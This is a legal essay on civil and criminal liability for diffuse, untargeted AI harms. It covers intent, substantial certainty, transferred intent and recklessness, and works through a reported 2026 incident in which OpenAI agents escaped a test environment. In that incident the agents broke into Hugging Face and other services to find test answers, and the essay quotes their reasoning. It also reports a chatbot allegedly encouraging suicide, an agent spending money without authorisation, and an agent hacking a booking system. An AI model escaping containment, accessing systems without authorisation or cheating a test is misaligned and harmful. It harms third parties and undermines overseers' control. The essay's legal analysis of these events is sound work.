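# Liability for diffuse AI harms that no one aimed at any particular person

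## Diffuse harm and the basics of civil liability

Diffuse harm is injury or loss spread over many people whom nobody could have named in advance. Polluted air and badly tested drugs have long caused it. An artificial intelligence (AI) system can cause it too, because one company may supply the same model to hundreds of millions of people, and a fault that hurts only a tiny share of them still hurts thousands. Those people are called statistical victims, because the total number of injuries is predictable but nobody can say beforehand who will be hurt, and sometimes nobody can say afterwards who was.

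Tort law largely determines who pays for a harm. A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue. In the United States, state judges have made most tort law, case by case. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a primer for members of Congress, lists three purposes of tort law: to compensate the injured, to deter dangerous conduct and to punish wrongdoers. Its examples, such as a surgeon who amputates the wrong leg or a motorist who kills someone while looking at a phone, are typical of the disputes on which judges formed the rules. Each involves one wrongdoer, one victim and a clear link between them.

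An AI system with millions of users rarely produces a case like that. The developer, which trains or supplies the model, may never deal with the injured person, and a deployer, which uses the model in a product or task, often comes between them. Yet much of the regulation of AI is left to tort law. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, calls advance regulation of the most capable general-purpose models "anemic" and expects judge-made tort law to govern their development until that changes.

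Liability alone may not deter diffuse harm well enough. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) warns that harm scattered over many victims or jurisdictions creates practical obstacles to lawsuits, and that, partly for this reason, even a perfectly calibrated liability regime would deter too little. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are "diffuse, delayed, or difficult to trace".

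### Four kinds of diffuse harm

Some diffuse harms are rare and serious, and fall on the product's own users. Most of the first American tort suits over chatbots concern harms of this kind. On 6 November 2025, plaintiffs filed seven of the complaints that Ramakrishnan lists, all against OpenAI in California. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a family alleged that a chatbot encouraged an underage user's suicide. A federal court in Florida refused to dismiss the claim in 2025, and the companies agreed to settle in January 2026. The risk was diffuse when the developer released the model, but by the time such a case reaches a lawyer, the victim is identifiable and the claim is large enough to be worth bringing.

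When a loss of a few dollars is repeated across millions of accounts, the total may be enormous while no single victim has a reason to sue. Tucker (2023), a computer scientist at Cornell, discusses this problem under the heading "Cheap Injury, Expensive Trials". ARI's *AI Liability Report: The Stick, the Carrot and the Net* (2025) cites a reported case in which OpenAI's agent Operator spent a user's money without authorisation, and warns that such errors could multiply as more people use agents. *Artificial Intelligence and Aggregate Litigation* (2026) records that lawsuits over AI tools have begun in health insurance, consumer finance, employment and privacy. Not every loss in those fields is small, but one automated rule can affect many people at once.

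Other victims never used the product. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine a user who tells a model to make money, and the model hacks into bank accounts without being asked to. They also imagine a criminal who builds a destructive computer worm using a model that a company released without decent safeguards. In both cases, the developer has no contract with the owners of the hacked accounts or infected machines. Something close to the first case has since happened. In July 2026, an agent running on OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, as Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *What OpenAI's rogue agent really did in the Hugging Face hack*.

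A single catastrophe is the extreme case. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, name cyberattacks, bioweapon misuse and loss of human control over AI. One event harms all the victims, and nobody could have foreseen who they would be. Such an event may well be easier to notice than a gradual rise in an injury rate, but its size can reduce what victims recover. Van der Merwe and colleagues observe that judges sometimes limit liability they consider "enormous" or "indeterminate". A company also cannot pay out more than it has.

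These kinds overlap. A worm that escapes from a developer's own laboratory and damages millions of machines injures strangers and may also be a catastrophe. Some damage that people blame on AI fits none of these kinds. Election interference and a decline in the quality of public information, for example, do not consist of injuries that particular people could sue over.

### Unintended, untargeted, untraceable

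These words mean different things, and an AI harm can fit one of them without fitting the others, though people often use them almost interchangeably.

"Unintended" describes the defendant's state of mind, so it rules out liability only for intentional wrongs. The same is true in English law. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert body that sets out how existing law applies to new technology, published a statement on "non-deliberate" AI harms by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* explains that people may be liable for harm they did not intend. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability: no regulation, no caselaw, no problem for English law*, the Taskforce finds it "not impossible" that a developer could be liable for someone else's misuse of its model, though it expects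 such cases to be rare.

A company also gains little by arguing that nobody asked the model to do what it did. The law treats an AI system as an object that can injure but cannot bear responsibility. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) compares this to the law's treatment of dogs. The defendant therefore has to be a person or a firm. A California statute goes further and bars defendants from pleading that the AI acted autonomously. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues argue in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (2026) that calling an agent "rogue" hides the managers who set its goals and guardrails, and that investigators who start from the model's behaviour "risk building the company's defense for it". They seem right about where investigators should look, but someone still has to prove that the managers' decisions were careless.

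A harm is untargeted when the person who causes it has not chosen a particular victim. The harm may still be intended, as when a man leaves a bomb in a market to kill whoever is there. A company may also know from its own figures that a product will injure about two thousand people next year without knowing who they will be. Whether that knowledge counts as intent depends on the substantial-certainty test, under which a person intends a result if he knows it is practically certain to follow.

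Whether a harm is untraceable depends on the evidence available afterwards. A thief who uses an AI system to steal one woman's bank password has both intended and targeted the theft, but she may never learn that AI was involved. The distinction between untraceable, unintended and untargeted harm matters in practice because a legal change that solves one problem may not solve another. For example, a legislature could make developers liable without proof of fault. That would make most arguments about what they intended irrelevant, but it would not help the woman identify the developer.

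There is dispute over how often harm from general-purpose AI will leave enough evidence to trace its cause. Bengio and colleagues say it is uncertain whether existing liability rules suit such systems, for several reasons. Researchers often cannot follow how a particular input led to a particular output. Companies do not publish full details of how they manage risk, so outsiders struggle to tie an injury to a specific design choice. Responsibility is split among the developer, the firm that builds an application on the model, the deployer and the user, and a fault in one model can spread to every application that depends on it. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes the result as a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each firm can plausibly blame another.

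*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) concludes that law built on traceable causal chains is increasingly ill-equipped for AI. But *Operational Agency* (2026) points out that courts already wrestle with complex causation in pollution and drug cases, and *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) denies that AI raises categorically new questions of accountability. The latter concedes that even a detailed investigation may fail to isolate a cause. Its example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving test vehicle in Arizona in 2018, where the possible causes included poor human oversight, inadequate sensor programming and a flaw in the system as a whole. This weakens the case for treating AI harm as a familiar problem less than it might seem to, because all of those possible causes lay within one company's test programme, so there was little doubt about whom to sue. When a general-purpose model reaches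 its victim through several other firms, even that can be unclear.

### What a claimant has to prove

Most claims over unintended harm will rest on negligence, the failure to take the care that a reasonable person would take against foreseeable harm. Ramakrishnan considers negligence the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under current American law. The claimant (the plaintiff, in American usage) must ordinarily show that every element of the tort is more likely true than not.

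The defendant must have owed the claimant a duty of care. For physical injury and property damage, a company owes this duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, with or without a contract. *New Duty and Causation Analysis* (For The Defense, 2010) explains that the Restatement (Third) of Torts, the American Law Institute's influential summary of American case law, presumes such a duty in all but exceptional cases. The defendant must also have breached the duty by failing to take reasonable care. Courts judge this in light of expert opinion, safety statutes and industry practice, so a developer that skips a test all its competitors run would need to explain why.

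Causation has two parts, factual cause and proximate cause. To prove factual cause, the claimant must usually show that the injury would not have happened "but for" the breach. This is difficult when an AI system merely raises the rate of an injury that also has other causes, because the best available evidence may be a probability of causation, the chance that the defendant caused a given person's harm. Proximate cause limits liability to injuries connected directly enough to the breach, and typically to those the defendant could reasonably have anticipated. The Restatement (Third) instead uses the term "scope of liability", and limits it to "those harms that result from the risks that made the actor's conduct tortious". In a standard teaching example, an adult hands a loaded gun to a child, who drops it and breaks somebody's toe. Handing over the gun was careless because the child might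 fire it, so the broken toe falls outside the adult's scope of liability.

Finally, the damage must be of a kind the law recognises, such as personal injury or property damage. Courts have been less willing to hear negligence claims for purely economic loss, according to the Congressional Research Service. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer whose carelessness causes its AI sales agent to defraud a customer. Existing negligence doctrine gives the customer no claim against the developer, because the duty to avoid economic or emotional injury arises only in narrow circumstances. Small losses to very many people are mostly economic, so this gap affects them most.

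### The ladder of fault

Torts differ in how much fault the claimant must prove. Some require deliberate injury, some require no fault at all, and negligence falls in between.

| Standard | What the claimant must show about the defendant | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | A purpose of causing the result, or knowledge that it was substantially certain | A driver steers into a cyclist |
| Recklessness | Disregard of a known or obvious serious risk that nothing could justify | A driver races through a crowded crossing |
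| Negligence | A failure to take reasonable care against foreseeable harm | A driver looks at a phone and hits a pedestrian |
| Strict liability | Neither a state of mind nor a lack of care | A firm's carefully stored explosives go off in a town |

An intentional tort takes more to prove than negligence or strict liability, but a defendant who commits one is more likely to owe punitive damages, which are money beyond compensation, meant to punish and deter. Under strict liability, the claimant does not have to prove fault but must still prove causation and damage. Product liability makes the makers and sellers of a defective product liable for the harm it causes, and the injured person must also show that the product was defective when the defendant sold it. Lawyers usually classify product liability as strict liability, though van der Merwe and colleagues call it a mix of stricter and more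 negligence-like standards that varies from state to state.

What a developer knew can change its level of fault for the same release. A company that never tested for an obvious danger may be negligent. If it ran the test, saw a serious danger and released the model anyway for no good reason, it begins to look reckless.

### Civil and criminal liability

A crime is a wrong against the public, and the state prosecutes it. The prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, normally including a guilty state of mind, and a conviction can bring prison or a fine that goes to the state. A tort claim belongs to the injured person, who has to meet a lower standard of proof and, if the claim succeeds, usually receives a payment. One act can lead to both, so someone who punches a bystander may be prosecuted and also have to pay the victim's dental bill.

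Regulators can fine a company for ignoring a safety rule before anyone gets hurt, whereas a claim for compensation requires an injury and someone to bring the claim. People who have lost very little, or who don't know what caused their loss, seldom come forward, so the lighter standard of proof doesn't help them.

### An invented example

A single hypothetical example makes legal doctrines easier to compare. In this one, an AI assistant has 200 million users, and each year 10 in every 100,000 of them suffer a certain serious injury, for a total of 20,000 injuries. The developer then releases an update that raises the rate to 11 in 100,000, or 22,000 injuries a year. Each injury costs $1 million, and a fix would have cost $500 million.

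## Intent: knowing that someone will be hurt, but not who

Suppose the developer's analysts predict the 2,000 extra injuries before the update goes out. Nobody at the company wants the injuries, and nobody can say which users will suffer them, but the company releases the update anyway. Whether it has injured those people intentionally depends on how the law treats knowing that harm will occur without wanting to cause it.

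Under Section 1 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a person intends a consequence if he acts "with the purpose of producing that consequence" or "knowing that the consequence is substantially certain to result". The standard teaching case for the second kind of intent in American law schools is *Garratt v. Dailey* (1955), in which a five-year-old boy in Washington State moved a chair just as a woman was about to sit on it. She fell and broke her hip. The state's Supreme Court held that, even if he did not want to hurt her, he could be liable for battery, the tort of harmful or offensive contact, if he knew with substantial certainty that she would try to sit where the chair had been.

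Substantial certainty means much more than a high risk. A driver who overtakes on a blind bend despite thinking a crash quite likely is consciously disregarding a risk, which is recklessness rather than intent.

### How far knowledge reaches

Read literally, the second branch would make most large enterprises intentional wrongdoers. According to comment e, part of the official commentary on section 1, someone who commissions a high-rise building can confidently predict that some workers will be seriously injured, but does not intend those injuries. The same is true of a railway company that can predict deaths and a knife manufacturer that can predict cut fingers. The comment would limit the second branch to defendants who know they will hurt one particular person, or someone in "a small class of potential victims" in a localised area. Its stated reason is that the test becomes less persuasive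 as the victims become harder to identify, the period grows longer and the causal chain becomes more complicated.

This limit is in the commentary, not the rule, so a court could adopt the definition and draw the line elsewhere. Older decisions conflict. In *Bradley v. American Smelting* (1985), a copper smelter's tall chimney had spread arsenic and cadmium over a wide area, including the land of a couple four miles away. The Supreme Court of Washington held that the company had the intent needed for trespass because it must have known that the particles would come down somewhere. In *Shaw v. Brown & Williamson* (1997), a truck driver blamed his lung cancer on a colleague's cigarettes and sued the manufacturer for battery. A federal judge in Maryland found that the manufacturer lacked the necessary intent because, although it may have known that smoke would reach some non-smokers, it did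 not know that smoke would reach any particular one. *Bradley* is the better precedent for a claimant with a diffuse harm, but trespass requires only an intent to enter land. It is easier to show that a company knew its dust would land on property than that it knew someone would fall ill.

The builder example is harder to reconcile with comment e than the comment suggests. Suppose a contractor plans a tunnel that will take five years and 400 workers, and his records suggest that three of them will die. Four hundred people on one site could well count as a small class in a localised area. Nearly everyone would say that the contractor still lacks intent. If so, the reason must be that the project is long and the deaths could come from many separate accidents. But if he sends six men into a trench that he knows will collapse on them that afternoon, he has intended the injury, even if he does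 not know which of them will be hurt.

A bomber who wants to kill people in a crowded market intends their deaths, because purpose is enough. Suppose instead that he wants only to destroy a rival's stall and regrets that shoppers will be hurt. He still intends their injuries, although he could not name any of them, because he knows that the blast will directly hit people within a few metres in the next minute. *Intentional Torts*, a Canadian text, gives the similar example of a defendant who fires into a crowd, hits one person, and cannot escape liability by claiming that he meant to hit someone else.

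The AI developer with 200 million users meets none of comment e's conditions. Its potential victims live all over the world, the injuries will come at unpredictable times over a year, and each will depend on what a particular user was doing. A judge who follows the comment would reject a claim of intentional injury even if the analysts' forecast were exactly right.

### Simons on statistical knowledge

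Kenneth Simons, an American scholar of tort and criminal law, defends a version of that limit as a principle rather than a convenience for big business in *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012). He distinguishes individualised knowledge, such as the trench contractor's, from the statistical knowledge that comes from running an activity on a large scale.

The argument's first premise is that knowingly causing serious harm is usually far worse than carelessly risking it. A motorist who drives on, knowing that the car will crush a man lying in the road, has done something close to killing him on purpose. The second premise is that a large enterprise can be just as certain of causing harm. The tunnel contractor may be surer that somebody will die than the motorist was. Yet most people would say that a contractor who takes every sensible precaution has done nothing wrong. The degree of certainty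 therefore cannot explain the difference between him and the motorist. Nor can the fact that the contractor doesn't know who will die, since the man with the bomb doesn't know either.

The contractor's certainty is different because it comes from adding together many small risks, each of which may be worth taking to build the tunnel. Simons concludes that acceptable risks do not add up to a grave wrong merely because the total is predictable.

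The invented update adds an injury risk of 1 in 100,000 a year for each user. If the developer had 2,000 users, the chance of at least one extra injury in a year would be about 2 per cent. With 100,000 users it would be 63 per cent, and with 500,000 it would be above 99 per cent. With 200 million, an extra injury would be practically certain. The update and its testing are the same in every case, but if statistical knowledge counted as intent, a start-up that released the update would be at most careless, while a large company would be a deliberate wrongdoer.

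Good products would be treated no better. A different update might halve the original injury rate, preventing 10,000 injuries a year, but cause a new kind of injury in 1 user in 100,000. Its developer would know that the update would injure 2,000 people.

One good objection is that a software developer can expose 200 million people to a risk with a single decision, whereas the tunnel contractor's risks accumulate through thousands of decisions over five years. By the time the developer's managers decide, someone has already added up the expected injuries, and they are choosing between 20,000 and 22,000. A defender of Simons can answer that the update's benefits also grow with the number of users, so one large decision is justified whenever the many small ones would be. That seems right for an update that leaves people better off, but it is less convincing when the benefit goes mainly to the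 company.

Another objection involves a man who puts a poisoned capsule into one of a million bottles of painkillers, out of curiosity about how the police will react. Each buyer's risk is tiny, but someone will almost certainly die. Few people would hesitate to call him a murderer, although he knows only the odds that any particular buyer will die. The natural reply is that no buyer's risk was justified, so there were no acceptable risks to add up. But the argument then protects only those whose risks are worth taking, which excludes the developer in the invented example. If each injury is valued at $1 million, the update costs each user an expected $10 a year, and the developer could have removed that risk for $2.50 per user. The developer has therefore wronged each user separately, and the remaining dispute is over how seriously.

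Most of the practical consequences depend on that dispute. A finding of intent makes punitive damages more likely, but it may also make it harder for victims to collect, because liability insurance commonly excludes injuries that the policyholder expected or intended. A broad knowledge rule would also discourage developers from forecasting injuries, since the forecast would be the evidence against them. For these reasons, Simons seems to have the better argument about whether to call this intent. An unjustified release still deserves a severe response, but recklessness is a more natural basis for it.

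### Transferred intent

In *Talmage v. Smith*, a Michigan case of 1894, a man threw a stick at a boy on the roof of his shed, missed, and hit another boy in the eye. He was still liable to the second boy, because his intent to hit the first counted as intent to hit the second. Lawyers call this transferred intent. Intent can also transfer between certain torts, as when someone fires a gun to frighten a trespasser and wounds him.

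Transferred intent can cover a victim whom the defendant never had in mind, but only if the defendant had a wrongful intent towards someone else. The man with the stick meant to hit someone. A developer that hopes nobody will get hurt has no wrongful purpose towards any user, so it has no intent that could transfer to the users who are hurt. A claimant might reply that the developer knew *some* user would suffer, and that this intent towards an unknown user should transfer to the actual victim. That reply assumes that such knowledge is intent, but under comment e it is not.

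If a criminal uses a model to attack one company and the damage spreads to others, transferred intent may well help the others sue the criminal. The doctrine does not apply to the developer unless the developer shared the criminal's purpose.

### When the system seems to have the aim

The discussion so far has treated the AI system as a product with an injury rate. An agent, which carries out a task through a series of its own actions, raises a different problem because its behaviour can look deliberate when no human intended it.

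Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, law professors at Yale, take up this problem in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). Many legal rules depend on a state of mind. A politician who sues an American newspaper for defamation, for example, must show that it knew its story was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Ayres and Balkin argue that present AI systems have no intentions in the human sense. A company could therefore escape such a rule by replacing an employee with a machine. If a chatbot invents a bribery allegation, a court may find no guilty state of mind in either the chatbot or the company, and the politician would then get no compensation.

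They propose treating an AI program as a risky agent that acts on behalf of people, and judging it by objective standards rather than by its state of mind. A court could ask whether the company took reasonable care to reduce the risk, hold it strictly liable, or presume that it intended the reasonably foreseeable consequences of its actions. All of these standards ultimately apply to the people and firms that design, deploy and use the program.

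The presumption of intent is the most ambitious of the three and is hard to reconcile with comment e. Harm to some unknown user is often foreseeable, so if foreseeability were enough to establish intent, the builder and the knife manufacturer would again be intentional wrongdoers. A reasonable care standard avoids this problem, but it gives the same conduct a milder label than it would carry if a human employee had done it on purpose.

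*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a forum post written shortly after the Hugging Face intrusion, takes the opposite approach and proposes that anyone who deploys a model be liable for its actions as if they had acted themselves. Where liability depends on intent, the court would ask whether the AI acted with intent, "even if no-one at the company did so". The rule would extend to criminal law, much as corporations are liable for crimes their employees commit on their behalf. It aims to make companies spend money on preventing harm rather than on paperwork that proves them blameless.

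Despite the title, this combines two different rules. Under no-fault liability nobody's intent matters, whereas the post would have courts decide what a machine was trying to do. One commenter objected that an owner should pay the medical bills when his dog bites someone, but that it would be "deranged" to treat him as if he had bitten the victim himself. The post's author answered that an AI agent resembles an employee more than a dog. Another commenter doubted that this helps, because prosecutors seldom charge a company over one junior employee's misconduct. The best reply in the thread was that they could charge the employee, who would also lose access to the company's computers. Nobody can prosecute a model, and the company may go on running it. (Whether an employer's civil liability for its staff, known as vicarious liability, should extend to AI agents is a separate question.)

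### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face and other firms during a test of the models' cybersecurity abilities. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models were responsible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, traces most of the activity to a research model that the company never meant to release and was running with reduced safeguards. The agents were trying to cheat on the test by finding the answers elsewhere. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot" and said that the agents had taken dangerous actions "that no human directed".

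Hugging Face was the main victim. The agents obtained some of its private data and copied private test material into a public dataset. They also entered an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company. As of July, OpenAI had counted four accounts that agents had entered on four other services, plus a few more from other tests. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data.

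The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, alleges similar attacks on code databases, public information websites and foreign government databases that hold health information. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes a smaller incident in Australia. A man asked his AI agent to get him into a full fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else.

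Hacking offences fit these facts badly. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) points out that section 1 of Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires a person who intends to secure unauthorised access, which nobody at OpenAI appears to have done. The law firm thinks the same conduct by a human being would probably fall under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but that statute also requires intentional access. Even its offence of recklessly causing damage applies only if the hacker gained access intentionally, so proving that OpenAI was reckless about containing its agents would not be enough. Mills's *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (2026) reported in mid-October that prosecutors had filed no criminal charges, and that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy had introduced a bill to extend the US act to operators of AI agents.

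A claimant might try the substantial-certainty test instead, but the evidence about what OpenAI knew is mixed. By OpenAI's own account, one of its teams saw agents reaching the internet without permission in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July did not grasp how significant this was. American courts disagree over whether a company knows something when its employees each know only part of it. Accounts of how OpenAI discovered the problem also differ. OpenAI says its own monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July and that it then notified Hugging Face. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI claims it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

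Even if a company knew full well that its agents kept escaping, the problem of comment e would remain. A company that has lost control of its agents 80 times can be fairly sure that it will happen again if it changes nothing, but it can't know whose systems they will enter next. California argues in its complaint that almost any business with an internet connection could be at risk. That is a good reason to call the testing dangerous to the public, but it is also close to an admission that the potential victims are not a small class.

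Under the rival approach, in which courts look for intent in the system, there is more evidence here than usual. OpenAI published extracts from the text that its agents produced while reasoning. In one, an agent described the intrusion as "arguably unauthorized" and then referred to the goal of finding the solution. That note would be damning if a human hacker had written it. But another agent wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused until a different agent sent it a signal to go ahead. There were hundreds of agents, according to the complaint, so a court that wanted to attribute their aim to OpenAI would have to choose among them and decide how far such text is reliable evidence of an aim. Ayres and Balkin's approach avoids this inquiry, because the court would only have to decide whether OpenAI tested its models with reasonable care.

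### What authorities and claimants have done since

State officials acted first. In the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), dated 4 August, a group of attorneys general told OpenAI that it might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws, and asked it to preserve its records. The Iowa Attorney General (2026), who led the group, named the 14 other states in it and said they wanted the tests to stop until OpenAI could show that it could run them safely. On 24 August, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena.

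Hugging Face, the one victim with an obvious claim, has been friendlier. In the company's first announcement, its chief executive, Clem Delangue, thanked OpenAI for its collaboration. A commenter on the forum post suggested that Hugging Face could sue for cleanup costs, but that technically sophisticated firms prefer to stay on good terms so that others will share information with them.

Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology filed a complaint against OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. The complaint relies on California's computer crime statute, which covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer system or causes someone else to access one. To prove knowledge, the nonprofit alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were "running amok", in the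 words of Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. It also cites the California statute that bars defendants from pleading that an AI acted autonomously, to answer the argument that the agents did the hacking. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

That California statute may help the nonprofit less than it hopes. It removes a defence, but the claimant still has to prove each element of the claim, including that OpenAI acted knowingly. The suit has a real chance if it is enough that OpenAI knew agents were out of control. It looks much weaker, at least on the facts OpenAI has published, if OpenAI had to know that the agents were entering Hugging Face's systems.

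California's own lawsuit, filed on 16 November, avoids most of this difficulty. It relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). Neither requires proof that anyone at OpenAI meant to enter another firm's systems. The state instead argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. The state wants a court order to change the company's practices, repayment of money that people and organisations lost, and civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation. It also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking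 court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the state was singling the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

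## Recklessness: consciously taking an unjustified risk

A developer that releases the update despite a forecast of 2,000 extra injuries probably has not intended them, but it may have been reckless. Proving recklessness has practical advantages for victims. *The Wreckage of Recklessness* (Rapp, 2008) explains that it can lead to punitive damages, as proving intent can, and can defeat a defence that the victim was careless too. Liability insurance also usually covers reckless injuries, though not intended ones. A bill in Illinois would shield frontier developers from some claims unless they acted recklessly or intentionally, so victims may have to prove at least recklessness to bring those claims.

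### Three definitions

Many American states based their criminal law on the *Model Penal Code*, a template statute. Under its section 2.02(2)(c), a person is reckless if he "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" and doing so is a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave. Judges in civil cases often borrow this definition.

Section 2 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts defines recklessness for civil claims. The defendant must know of the risk, or know facts that would make it obvious to someone else in his position. The precaution he failed to take must also have been so easy, compared with the size of the risk, that omitting it shows indifference.

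The leading English case, *R v G* (2003), is a criminal one. Two boys aged 11 and 12 set fire to newspapers behind a shop, and the fire spread to the building. Under the test English courts then used, a person who gave no thought to an obvious risk could be reckless. The House of Lords abandoned that test and held that a defendant must be aware of the risk, and that taking it must be unreasonable in the circumstances known to him.

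| | Model Penal Code | Restatement (Third) | *R v G* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Conscious disregard of the risk | Knowledge of the risk, or of facts that make it obvious | Awareness of the risk |
| Size of risk | Substantial | No fixed minimum | No fixed minimum |
| Lack of justification | Unjustifiable | A precaution was very easy compared with the risk | Unreasonable in the known circumstances |
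| Departure from proper conduct | Gross deviation from law-abiding behaviour | Failure to take the precaution shows indifference | No separate requirement |

### Danger to nobody in particular

None of these definitions requires a particular victim. Extreme-indifference murder, the gravest crime of recklessness in American law, shows this most clearly. The Model Penal Code provision reproduced in Open Casebook's *Homicide* makes a reckless killing murder if the circumstances show "extreme indifference to the value of human life". The D.C. Court of Appeals gives the example of someone who fires into a room he knows is occupied by several people. An Alabama decision, *King v. State*, adds the example of driving a speedboat through a group of swimmers.

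The gunman need not know or care whom he will hit. In Colorado, the killer must show indifference to "human life generally", as the Colorado Supreme Court (2023) noted. According to the commentary in the New Mexico Supreme Court's model jury instruction *UJI 14-203 NMRA* (2025), courts there have generally limited the crime to acts that endanger more than one person. The number of people in danger therefore helps to prove murder in New Mexico, whereas under Comment e a large class of potential victims is a reason to doubt intent.

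English law has no equivalent crime, since recklessness is not enough for murder there. An American prosecutor would be unlikely to succeed by comparing a software company to the gunman, who puts each person in the room in great danger for no benefit to anyone. The comparison helps a civil claimant only to show that someone can be a victim of recklessness even if the defendant did not know who they were.

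### A tiny risk to each of 200 million users

American courts have no settled view of whether a risk as small as the invented update's, 1 in 100,000 a year for each user, is enough. Rapp found judges who required near-certain harm and others who were satisfied if the defendant knew that harm *could* follow. Their treatment of drunk drivers suggests that the odds are not decisive. By Rapp's estimate, only about 3 people are injured for every 10,000 car trips made after drinking, but courts readily call drunk drivers reckless. (The estimate counts everyone who drove within two hours of having a drink, so the risk from someone who is really drunk must be higher.)

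Even so, the update is about 30 times less dangerous to each user than one such trip is to the people on the road, so a claimant would want to add up the risks to all users. The Massachusetts courts' model instruction for civil juries, *Recklessness* (2022), supports this because the jury must decide whether the conduct made it highly likely that "someone" would suffer serious injury or die. With 2,000 injuries expected, that outcome is virtually certain.

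The tunnel contractor can also expect deaths, but he has not disregarded the risk if he has taken every sensible precaution. Disregard is a separate element of the claim, so a court can count the total risk without finding every large enterprise reckless.

Under the Restatement (Third), a court compares the risk with the cost of avoiding it. Rapp's example is a drunk driver who could have taken a $10 taxi. If a crash injury costs $1 million, each trip after drinking carries an expected harm of about $300, or 30 times the fare. For the invented update, the expected harm is $10 per user and the fix costs $2.50 per user, a ratio of only four to one. Skipping the fix looks negligent, but a court might well doubt that it shows indifference. If the fix had cost $5 million in total, or 2.5 cents per user, the ratio would have been 400 to one and the case for recklessness would have been strong.

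This comparison also treats large and small companies differently, but for a better reason than the substantial-certainty test does. For a start-up with 2,000 users, the $500 million fix would cost $250,000 per user to remove a $10 risk. Nobody would expect the start-up to pay for it, though it might have to warn its users or hold back the update. For the company with 200 million users, the same fix would cost $2.50 per user.

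Critics of section 2 object that it could make taking a tiny risk reckless merely because a precaution was almost free. Rapp thinks such conduct lacks the immorality that people associate with recklessness, and predicted in 2008 that many courts would reject this part of the definition. The objection is persuasive when one person faces a trivial danger, but weaker when a company saves 2.5 cents per user and thousands of people are seriously injured as a result.

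Some courts also require that death or grave injury be likely if things go wrong. In *Sandler v. Commonwealth* (1995), a cyclist in Massachusetts hit an uncovered drain in a badly lit tunnel. The state's highest court did not consider such a fall likely to kill or gravely injure anyone, so it found no recklessness, even though the authority in charge knew about the poor lighting and had done nothing. A court that follows *Sandler* would probably reject a recklessness claim over an AI system that causes millions of minor injuries.

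### Whether the benefits justify the risk

A developer will usually reply that its product does more good than harm, and all three definitions leave room for that reply. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206* quotes the Model Penal Code's drafters on the example of a surgeon, who may take even a substantial risk for a proper purpose without being reckless. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Recklessness*, which compares criminal law in several countries, describes an Australian case, *Aubrey*, in which the judges made the necessary degree of risk depend on the act's social utility. Ignoring a bare possibility of harm is reckless if the act has no social utility, as when someone tears a gas meter off a wall to steal the coins, but the possibility must be a real one if the act has some.

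AI models are useful, so a court would not treat releasing one like stealing a gas meter. But a model's overall benefits do not justify every risk of releasing it, just as a patient's need for an operation does not excuse a surgeon for using dirty instruments. If a developer could have spent another month on safeguards and kept nearly all of the model's benefits, the benefit to weigh against the avoidable risk is having the model a month earlier.

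Some developers may argue that delay is dangerous because a less careful rival would release first. Under *R v G*, a court would judge the developer on the circumstances as it believed them to be, including any sincere belief about the rival's plans. The court would still decide whether the risk was reasonable in those circumstances, so the developer's confidence in its own mission is no defence. The argument is also hard to limit, since every company in a race could make it about the others.

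Over-optimism is a more sympathetic excuse. Rapp cites more than 250 studies in which people thought bad events were less likely to happen to them than to others, and argues that this makes "conscious disregard" unrealistic. A driver who knows the statistics may honestly believe that he will get home safely. That excuse hardly works for a company with 200 million users and a reliable injury forecast, because some of those users are bound to be injured.

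### What a company knew

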